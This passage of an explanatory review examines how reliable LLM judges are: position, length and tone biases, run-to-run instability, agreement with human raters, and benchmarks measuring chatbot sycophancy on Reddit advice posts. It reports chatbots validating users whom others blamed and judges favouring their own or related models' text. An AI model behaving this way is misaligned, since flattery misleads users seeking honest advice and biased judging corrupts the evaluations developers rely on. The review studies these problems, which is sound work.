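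On average, the verdict changed with the order of the answers in 9.9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 17.3% of JudgeBench comparisons. The order influences most judges more when the right answer is harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, and both were also very accurate on JudgeBench.

To test for verbosity bias, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They interpret this as a large improvement since 2023, but caution that they tested only one prompt and one way of measuring length.

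Such a low correlation is surprising because Kirk and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores. Judges that usually agree with people should also favor longer answers somewhat, even if length itself doesn't affect their verdicts. The result may partly reflect how the researchers calculated it. A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it and see whether the verdict changes.

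### Large differences between tasks

A model that agrees well with people on one task may not do so on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of 11 models with 20 sets of human ratings. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench. Where possible, the models were given the same instructions as the human raters, plus a request to give only the label or score.

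The table gives the kappa between GPT-4o and people for seven sets of labels. The last column shows how well one person's labels matched the combined labels of several raters, where the researchers could estimate this.

| Task | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer that follows an instruction (LLMBar) | 0.84 | – |
| Checking a summary for factual errors (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
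| Rating replies in casual conversation (Persona Chat) | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Rating replies about a given topic (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Judging medical safety | 0.01 | – |
| Judging 350 conversations for safety (DICES, ordinary raters) | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| Judging 990 conversations for safety (DICES) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o almost matched a person at checking summaries, but was far worse than one at rating conversation. On the DICES conversations, it disagreed with people more often than expected by chance. Some models refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a label, which was part of the difficulty. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these unusable responses with random ones, but this pulls kappa towards zero, so it doesn't explain negative values. Five of the six models in their main results had negative values on all three DICES sets, which suggests either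 that models and people understood the question differently or that there was a problem with how the labels were matched.

When scoring on a scale, all 11 models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up well. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a disadvantage for developers, who mainly use judges to rate chatbot output.

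The models in this study are now old, and the JudgeBench results show how much judges have improved at tasks with a correct answer. But agreement between judges and people still varies by a similar amount within single projects. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports this agreement for one set of explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the explanation identified the right task, 0.75 for the description, and 0.48 for the soundness of the plan to test it. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

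### Do judges match people as well as people match each other?

Defenders of LLM judges argue that, because people disagree with one another, a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree among themselves should be an acceptable replacement. Several recent studies report this level of agreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and LLM judges scored scientific work on three qualities. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

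*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, which is closer to judging advice. Six annotators each decided whether 30 chatbot responses broke a given rule. They agreed with the LLM judge 86.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71, and the kappa between annotators was within 0.05 of that. With only 90 different responses, the margin of error is roughly 0.15, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse than a person. The result still shows that a judge can apply a clearly stated rule about chatbot behaviour much as people do.

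Some of these comparisons give the judge an advantage. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* measures the judges' kappas against labels combined from five experts, but measures people's kappas between pairs of individuals. The combined labels are steadier than one expert's. The judge's kappa with each individual expert ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, so the judge would probably still have done well in a like-for-like comparison.

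Even a comparison between individuals can favour the judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). A judge that always gives the most typical answer can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another, without being any better at recognising quality. It also never represents people with minority views, such as the person who voted B.

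Zheng and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing votes with the majority. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85% of the time and individual people did so 90% of the time. This gap doesn't show whether people or GPT-4 would better predict a large panel's verdict, because the 90% comes almost entirely from the small size of the panels. There were only 1,343 votes on 821 comparisons, so a "majority" was often one or two people. If two people agree 81% of the time, and each disagreement counts as half a match, each person will match the "majority" in 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 90.5% of cases.

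Huang and colleagues go further, arguing that people agree too little about emotional support to serve as a standard, with a correlation of about 0.45 between raters. Their five judges, from different model families, had correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a group. They propose to trust the judges on other grounds, such as whether different judges rank chatbots the same way.

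Comparing 0.84 with 0.45 exaggerates the LLM judges' advantage, because the first figure is for a group of five judges and the second is for individual people. By the formula for averaging raters, five people with a correlation of 0.45 have a combined reliability of 0.80. Five LLM judges are therefore only slightly more reliable than five people, though they are much cheaper.

Agreement between LLM judges is also weak evidence that their scores are valid, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. When Huang and colleagues checked their judges against real emotional-support conversations, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with the supporters' self-ratings. A measure that handles tied ratings better gave only 0.15. They acknowledge that they have not asked people to score conversations with the same rubric, and that their tests do not replace such a study.

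*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal analysis. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among three LLM judges but only 0.09 among three human annotators. The judges' scores had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average scores. The paper warns against using judges as a direct substitute for people, but people who agree so little are also a poor standard. If one annotator's reliability is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. So the low correlations don't show whether the judges or the annotators were at fault.

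Human agreement is harder for an LLM judge to match when people agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967, so if a judge's scores differ substantially from theirs, inconsistent human rating is probably not the cause. Human agreement is much easier to match on the DICES conversations, where one person's labels had a kappa of only about 0.3 with those of the whole group.

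Even with equal agreement, one LLM judge isn't as useful as a panel of people. It makes much the same mistakes each time, so running it repeatedly doesn't bring the benefit of averaging several people's ratings. In Huang and colleagues' data, scores from different judges varied about 15 times as much as repeated scores from the same judge.

Agreement also depends on which people the judges are compared with. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges by their agreement with human annotators, and notes that its labels may reflect the cultural outlook of its North American raters. The judge that agrees most with these raters may agree less with users elsewhere, just as PRISM's rankings of chatbots changed from region to region.

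Bavaresco and colleagues point out that judges and people may agree because they share a bias. For example, if both prefer answers that assure a user she was right to shout at her sister, agreement will be high and the flattering chatbot will be rated higher. JudgeBench avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, but that method doesn't work for personal questions like whether she should apologise, which have no known answer.

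## What changes an LLM judge's verdict when quality does not?

A developer can test an LLM judge, even on questions with no known answer, by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. A judge that passes this test can still be wrong both times.

### The order of the answers

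Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. Suppose a judge compares two chatbots, X and Y, on 100 questions, once with X's answer first and once with Y's. The judge picks the same chatbot both times on 75 questions, choosing X on 40 and Y on 35. It picks the first answer both times on 20 questions, and the second answer both times on the other 5.

| | X shown first | Y shown first | Both orders |
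|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | 60 | 45 | 105 of 200 |
| Y wins | 40 | 55 | 95 of 200 |
| The first answer wins | 60 | 55 | 115 of 200 |

The verdict flips on 25% of the questions, and the first answer wins 57.5% of the comparisons.

X wins 60% of the time if it is always shown first, but 45% if Y is always shown first. Choosing the order at random takes no extra work and gives X 52.5% on average, but it leaves the unreliable verdicts in the data. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders identifies them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this method and counts a win only if the two verdicts agree. In the example, X would get 40 wins, Y 35, and the other 25 pairs would have no winner.

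Asking the judge twice about each pair would raise the cost of judging 1,000 pairs with GPT-6.1 Sol from $2.59 to $5.18, at the prices given in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). The developer also does not learn which answer is better in the 25 pairs without a winner.

A simple model explains why swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's verdict on some pairs but not others. Let d be how strongly the judge favours the content of the first answer over the second, and let b be a fixed advantage for first place. The judge picks the first answer if d + b is positive. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d but leaves b unchanged. With b = 0.4, a judge that favours an answer by 1 picks it in both orders, because 1 + 0.4 is positive and −1 + 0.4 is negative. A judge that favours it by only 0.3 picks whichever answer comes first,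 because 0.3 + 0.4 and −0.3 + 0.4 are both positive.

The model predicts that order matters mainly when two answers are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), LLM judges compared texts that people had already rated, and most of the position bias occurred in pairs with similar human ratings.

### Has position bias disappeared?

Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 on 439 pairs of answers. Because a judge may change its verdict by chance, they also sent each original prompt twice. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed 9.3% of its verdicts the second time. The researchers subtracted the rate of change after a repetition from the rate after a swap.

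With this correction, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but no more than 6% for any judge from 2026. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so that instruction alone was not enough to prevent the effect in the older models.

Other recent tests found larger effects. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% from the much stronger MiniMax models. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies that contained advertising. The average error rate after a swap was 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%.

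These rates are not directly comparable with Lukassen and colleagues' figures. *LLMAdBench* also counts a change to or from a tie as an error, and neither study describes subtracting the changes that would occur if the judge repeated the same comparison in the same order. Replies that differ mainly in how they present an advertisement may also be close in quality. Position bias is now small in some strong judges on some comparisons, but a developer can't assume it will be small on a new task.

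The position a judge favours also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of them and the first in both orders in one. Norman and colleagues had found little position bias in the same model on MT-Bench, so a developer can't use a judge's bias measured on one task to correct its verdicts on another.

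Asking a judge to compare each pair in both orders is wasteful when the judge is very sensitive to order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times for 78.7% of pairs in one dataset of long answers. A developer who counted only consistent wins would need two verdicts per pair and get a winner for at most about a fifth of pairs.

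Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They cost far less than ordinary LLM judges, but all eight had a position bias. A developer can average each answer's probability over both orders of the answers, so that each benefits equally from its position. This changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

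### Different verdicts on the same prompt

A language model normally picks its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A judge can therefore give a different explanation and verdict each time it receives the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The medians were lower, at 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, because a minority of questions produced most of the changes. For each judge, the rate was above 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, which can exceed half because the judge could also call a tie.

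Two runs of an LLM judge disagree more often than the share of minority verdicts suggests. If 20% of the judge's verdicts on a question favour one answer and 80% favour the other, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers. When each judge scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average difference between the two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Unstable verdicts on such pairs may be a sign that neither answer is clearly better. Verdicts should be unstable less often when one answer is plainly worse.

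The 13.6% may also include some position bias, because Yagubyan writes that the order of the answers varied at random across the 50 runs. He reports that with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answer A won most runs on 72% of questions, and he interprets this as a preference for the first answer. But if the order really varied, answer A was not always first. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own text, since GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A.

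Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from how the provider's computers process requests, for example from small rounding differences. A lower temperature doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. In a test with ten questions, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

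In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found even less stable verdicts from three open models on MT-Bench. Each judge compared the same answers three times. Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

Norman and colleagues' judges gave much more repeatable verdicts on the same benchmark, probably in large part because the researchers ran them at temperature 0 and limited their reasoning before the verdict. A judge's repeatability therefore depends on its settings as well as the model.

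### Does voting help?

A developer can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. For the least stable half of the questions, 50 runs were not enough.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether taking the majority verdict from three runs brought the judges closer to human labels. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with an article. The table shows the average of two accuracies, one for consistent summaries and one for inconsistent summaries, so that the more common label does not dominate.

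| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off random sampling (temperature 0) hurts accuracy, but the decreases of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than normal variation between runs. Temperature 0 may be a reasonable choice when a developer can do only one run.

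Majority voting reduces random errors, but it can make systematic errors more certain. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 80% of its runs on a question, the majority of 11 independent runs has about a 99% chance of being wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not reliably improve results, because the votes tended to contain the same errors.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* shows that an LLM judge can score consistently but agree poorly with people. Two small local models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 three times, using the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation between their scores and the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

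LLaMA was a more repeatable judge than Qwen but agreed less with people. Its scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. Subtracting a constant would correct the average but not the ranking of the responses. LLaMA's scores for mathematical answers had almost no correlation with people's (0.026), and because LLaMA was so repeatable, running it again would mostly have reproduced the same mistakes.

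A very small GPT-2 model wrote the responses, and many current judges are much stronger than these two, so the correlations may not apply to those judges. The study also doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a temperature of 0 would by itself make identical scores likely.

### Longer answers

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer answer regardless of its content. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers that contained a list by adding reworded copies of the items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%.

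In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues had a GPT-4 model compare answers from a version of GPT-4 with that same version's ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Some of this difference may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can include useful information that a short one leaves out.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between length and verdict, but they used existing answers, which differ in quality as well as length. The 2023 test added text without adding information, so comparing the two results can't show how much judges have improved.

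Two studies from 2026 tested padding. One of them, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless text to answers and reported a verbosity score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. This suggests that padding influences stronger judges less, though it still has some effect.

Lukassen and colleagues found that newer LLM judges penalise padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. They used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. When they padded the less clear answer, the five 2026 judges rarely switched to it. But padding the clearer answer led all five to wrongly change at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, the study's threshold for bias.

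A test that pads only the worse answer would miss a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias would correctly choose the other answer. Developers should therefore pad each answer in turn.

Some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable. If the better answer's only advantage was clarity, padding may have made it the worse of the two. To call a changed verdict an error, a researcher needs people to check that the originally better answer is still better after the padding.

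### Layout, wording and tone

Changes to an answer's appearance can also affect a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that rewrites answers and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. The program paraphrases the text, lengthens or shortens it, or adds blank lines, spaces or indentation. It also submits unchanged answers repeatedly.

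The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They graded student essays from 1 to 6 in the Persuade dataset and made yes-or-no safety judgments in HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged across the four. The row for changed layout combines the three layout tests.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
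| Unchanged answer, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed layout | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Lengthened | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more sensitive to layout than to wording, but the results for unchanged answers weaken this claim. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score less often for unchanged answers than for answers with a new layout. They may therefore have done poorly because they find essays hard to grade, not because of the blank lines and spaces. On HarmBench, changing the layout did reduce the share of expected scores, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced it far more than layout did.

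These differences are uncertain because each test used only about ten original answers, as each additional one is expensive. To measure the effect of layout more directly, a developer could compare each judge's scores for the same answer before and after the layout changes, regardless of whether either score is correct. Scoring the unchanged answer enough times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

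A poor test can also confuse one bias with another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for position bias by having the judge compare two identical answers, so any preference must come from their position. To test for style bias, it compares a formatted answer with a plain one, but always puts the formatted one first. Unless the judge also sees the pair in reverse order, a preference for the first answer will look like a preference for formatting.

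Tone can strongly affect a judge's verdict. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges also reacted to tone, at least as much as the 2024 judges did.

Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that these rewrites may have altered more than the tone, and only human ratings of the rewritten answers could settle this. Tone can also be part of an answer's quality. Someone who has just discovered a colleague's false expense claims may find an angry reply less helpful than a calm one, even if both recommend the same action.

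Statements outside the answers can influence a judge too. When the prompt claimed that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Two typed decision models built from it changed 26 and 27. The experiment doesn't show whether the further training or the different way of asking for a verdict caused the increase, so developers need to repeat these tests after changing either one. Anyone who knows what a judge rewards can also try to game its scores.

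### Favouring its own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of a related model. It is harder to test than position bias, because a developer can't swap the author of an answer and leave everything else unchanged. A strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better.

Questions with known answers help to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from a real difference in quality. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another chatbot's on 100 questions. Only the judge's answer is correct on 70 of them, and only the other chatbot's is correct on the remaining 30. The judge picks its own answer on all 70 and on 15 of the 30.

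| | Judge's own answer correct | Other chatbot's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70 | 30 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 70 | 15 |
| Unrelated judge picks the same answer | 70 | 9 |

In 100 verdicts, the judge picks its own answer 85 times, and 70 of those choices are correct. Not all of the other 15 show self-preference. An unrelated judge also picks the wrong answer on 9 of those questions, so it may simply have been convincing. If the two judges are equally good at recognising correct answers, the best estimate is that self-preference changes 6 verdicts in 100.

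*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether LLM judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from other texts better than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, their self-preference rose or fell accordingly. Hiding the author's name may therefore not prevent self-preference, because a judge can still recognise its own style.

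The 2025 study *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* used mathematics, factual questions and programming to separate bias from quality. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, because their answers were better. But when a strong model answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this error. Like JudgeBench, this method works only for questions with a known answer.

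Self-preference can extend to models trained on the judge's text. Developers often fine-tune a small chatbot on answers from a large one, then use the large model as the judge. *Preference Leakage*, another 2025 paper, found that judges favoured chatbots trained on the judges' own answers or on those of a related model. The small chatbot may have a different name and developer, so readers may not notice the connection.

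*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* avoids part of this problem by comparing only answers written by GPT-5.1, which is also the judge. Any general preference for GPT-5.1's style then applies to both answers. This works for comparing two ways of using the same model, but not for comparing models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged a sample of 50 questions and agreed moderately with GPT-5.1.

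A second judge from another developer is a useful check, but a disagreement doesn't show which judge is biased. The two may also share a bias if the second judge was trained on the first judge's answers. Developers who publish judge scores should therefore name both the judge and the models that wrote the chatbot's training answers.

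## Can LLM judges assess ethical behaviour?

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers who test chatbots on them need another standard. One option is the verdict of many strangers. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined such verdicts with an LLM judge. Yang and colleagues used this benchmark to trace sycophancy through training.

### Measuring sycophancy without a correct answer

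On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, such as "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), and vote on each other's comments. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts where the forum blamed the poster and paired each with its top-voted comment. They also used 3,027 general requests for advice from earlier studies, each with a human answer.

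They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. GPT-4o reads each question and answer and gives the answer three yes-or-no labels. An answer counts as validating if it shows understanding of the user's feelings, and as indirect if it makes suggestions instead of saying what to do or what was wrong. The third label, framing, records whether the answer accepts the user's assumptions without question. For each label, a chatbot's score is its share of "yes" labels minus the share for human answers, so a score of zero means that the two shares are equal.

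Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the averages, with gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | Models, general advice | People, general advice | Gap | Gap on posts where Reddit blamed the poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 63 | 57 |
| Accepting the framing | 88% | 60% | 28 | 34 |

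A model that supports a poster whom Reddit blamed might have different moral views from Reddit's rather than being sycophantic. To test for this, the researchers took 1,591 posts in which Reddit cleared the poster and the other person was clearly at fault. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's side, and each model judged both versions, answering only "YTA" or "NTA". A model with consistent views should not clear both people, whatever those views are. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

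This two-sided test comes closer to measuring moral judgement than the three labels do, but the retelling can change the case. In one pair, a daughter complains that her father arrives early to collect her and expects her to leave at once. In GPT-4o's version, the father asks whether he was wrong to prioritise "careful planning to account for traffic". A reader who saw only that version might reasonably decide that he did nothing wrong.

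A model that blames everyone would also get a perfect score. *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the paper (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reported that Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the posters Reddit blamed, but blamed 47% of those Reddit cleared. Gemini's low sycophancy may therefore be partly due to harshness.

### Checking the judge and the standard

To check GPT-4o's labels, three annotators each labelled 150 answers per measure. The table shows the annotators' agreement with one another and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority label.

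| Measure | Kappa among annotators | GPT-4o, raw agreement | GPT-4o, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.72 | 88% | 0.69 |
| Indirectness | 0.70 | 83% | 0.65 |
| Accepting the framing | 0.74 | 85% | 0.70 |

The annotators had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round, which probably raised their agreement. Other judge models gave similar sycophancy scores. GPT-4o therefore applies the three definitions much as these annotators did. But under the instructions for validation, a judge checks only whether an answer shows understanding of the user's feelings, not whether the user's conduct deserves support, so even reliable labels of this kind can't by themselves identify bad advice.

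Reddit's verdicts have weaknesses too. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues call Reddit an "imperfect proxy". They note that the forum's users tend to find posters not at fault, though critics consider these users too harsh, and that strangers lack the context a close friend would have. In the 2026 version, they add that the verdicts reflect Western and especially American norms. The human baseline also comes from people who can be blunt without facing consequences, so a chatbot that matched it exactly would not necessarily be a good adviser.

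*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies ELEPHANT's tests, using the same Reddit posts, to answers from chatbots' ordinary user interfaces and from the programming interfaces that researchers often use. Scores from one type of interface may not apply to the other.

### The same verdict in a kinder tone

Suppose a user asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister for forgetting her birthday. The table shows three possible replies and the labels that ELEPHANT's instructions would probably produce.

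| Reply | Says she was wrong | Validating | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you were wrong. She forgot a date, and you shouted at her in front of her children. Apologise." | Yes | No | No |
| "I can see why that hurt. Even so, I think you were wrong to shout. You might start by apologising, then tell her how you felt." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can see why that hurt. You might want to talk to her once you've both calmed down." | No | Yes | Yes |

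The first two replies give the same verdict but get opposite labels. The last two get the same labels, although only one tells the user she was wrong.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on ELEPHANT's Reddit posts. Psychologists call a reply receptive if it shows that the speaker has considered the other person's view, even when the speaker disagrees. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive while keeping their verdicts. Another model found the same verdict in 97.9% of cases. The judge labelled almost every rewritten comment as validating. The indirectness and framing scores also rose, but by less.

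Isley and colleagues had already reworded ELEPHANT's instructions because, with the earlier wording, their judge sometimes confused support for another person with support for the user. For example, when a comment told a poster to let a grieving sister mourn in her own way, the judge labelled it as validating the poster. ELEPHANT's published labels contain the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled answers that recommended empathy towards others.

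Isley and colleagues tested whether receptive replies are worse advice by showing 200 people pairs of replies that both blamed the poster. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale. The difference was 1.66 points among participants who thought the poster was wrong, so sympathy with the poster's case doesn't explain it. Rewriting chatbot replies, which were already more receptive, raised their ratings by only 0.13 points.

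Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. This is a guess by outsiders, since the researchers did not observe whether any poster listened or apologised. The rewrites may also have been more fluent than the Reddit comments, which would raise their ratings regardless of receptiveness.

The criticism mainly undermines the use of validation scores as a count of bad advice. ELEPHANT's 50-point gap could come from chatbots that gently tell people they were wrong, chatbots that excuse them, or both. The criticism doesn't apply to the two-sided test, because a model that can answer only "YTA" or "NTA" can't vary its tone. ELEPHANT's results show that the two measures can differ widely. On posts where Reddit blamed the poster, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 24B validated the user 45 and 47 points more often than people did, but Claude cleared both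 sides in 15% of the paired stories, compared with 67% for Mistral.

Isley and colleagues also tested whether models' verdicts favour the person asking. They gave each model the poster's own account and a neutral third-person version, and an LLM judge compared how much fault the model assigned to the poster in each. A score of 0.5 means that the model is as likely to be more lenient as it is to be harsher when it reads the poster's own account. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no tendency to favour the poster, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. This test may be easier to pass than ELEPHANT's two-sided one, because the neutral version still depends on what the poster chose to tell.

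Tone and verdict can be separated, but changing one can affect the other. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. When Claude wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, the score was 0.48.

### Four judges and three clinical experts

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026), by Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, compares language-model judges with three experts who have psychiatric training, a more qualified human standard than Reddit users. The study used 1,000 single messages from people seeking help, each with ten replies, one written by a person and nine by language models. The experts scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing who wrote it. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, so each judge gave 70,000 ratings.

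The table's consistency column shows how closely a judge matched the experts in ranking and spacing the models, where 1 is a perfect match. It does not reflect any general leniency, which the last column shows. Both columns give the range across the four judges.

| Quality | Experts' average scores for the nine models | Consistency with experts | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
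| Guidance | 3.07 to 4.51 | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 to 4.76 | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 3.62 to 4.60 | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20 to 4.72 | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 4.07 to 4.89 | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 4.08 to 4.89 | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.46 to 4.96 | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

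The judges ranked models well on guidance, informativeness and empathy, but their empathy scores were much too high. A developer could correct this by subtracting a constant, if the excess stayed the same for new chatbots. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are unreliable on safety and relevance, and that people need to supervise them there.

The benchmark contains too little dangerous advice to show how well a judge recognises it. The experts gave nearly every model a high safety score, and only half a point separates the best from the worst. When models differ so little, small errors can change their ranking, so even a careful judge can have low consistency with the experts. Lack of variation doesn't fully explain the low consistency on safety, however. The experts' scores for understanding and relevance have almost the same range as those for safety, yet GPT-4o and o4-mini were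 much more consistent with the experts on understanding than on safety.

The high figures also need careful interpretation. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before comparing judges with experts, which removes most of the errors in scoring individual replies. A consistency of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank chatbots, but weak evidence that it can assess a single reply to a distressed person. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only nine models. For GPT-4o on empathy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

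### Do judges assess manner better than substance?

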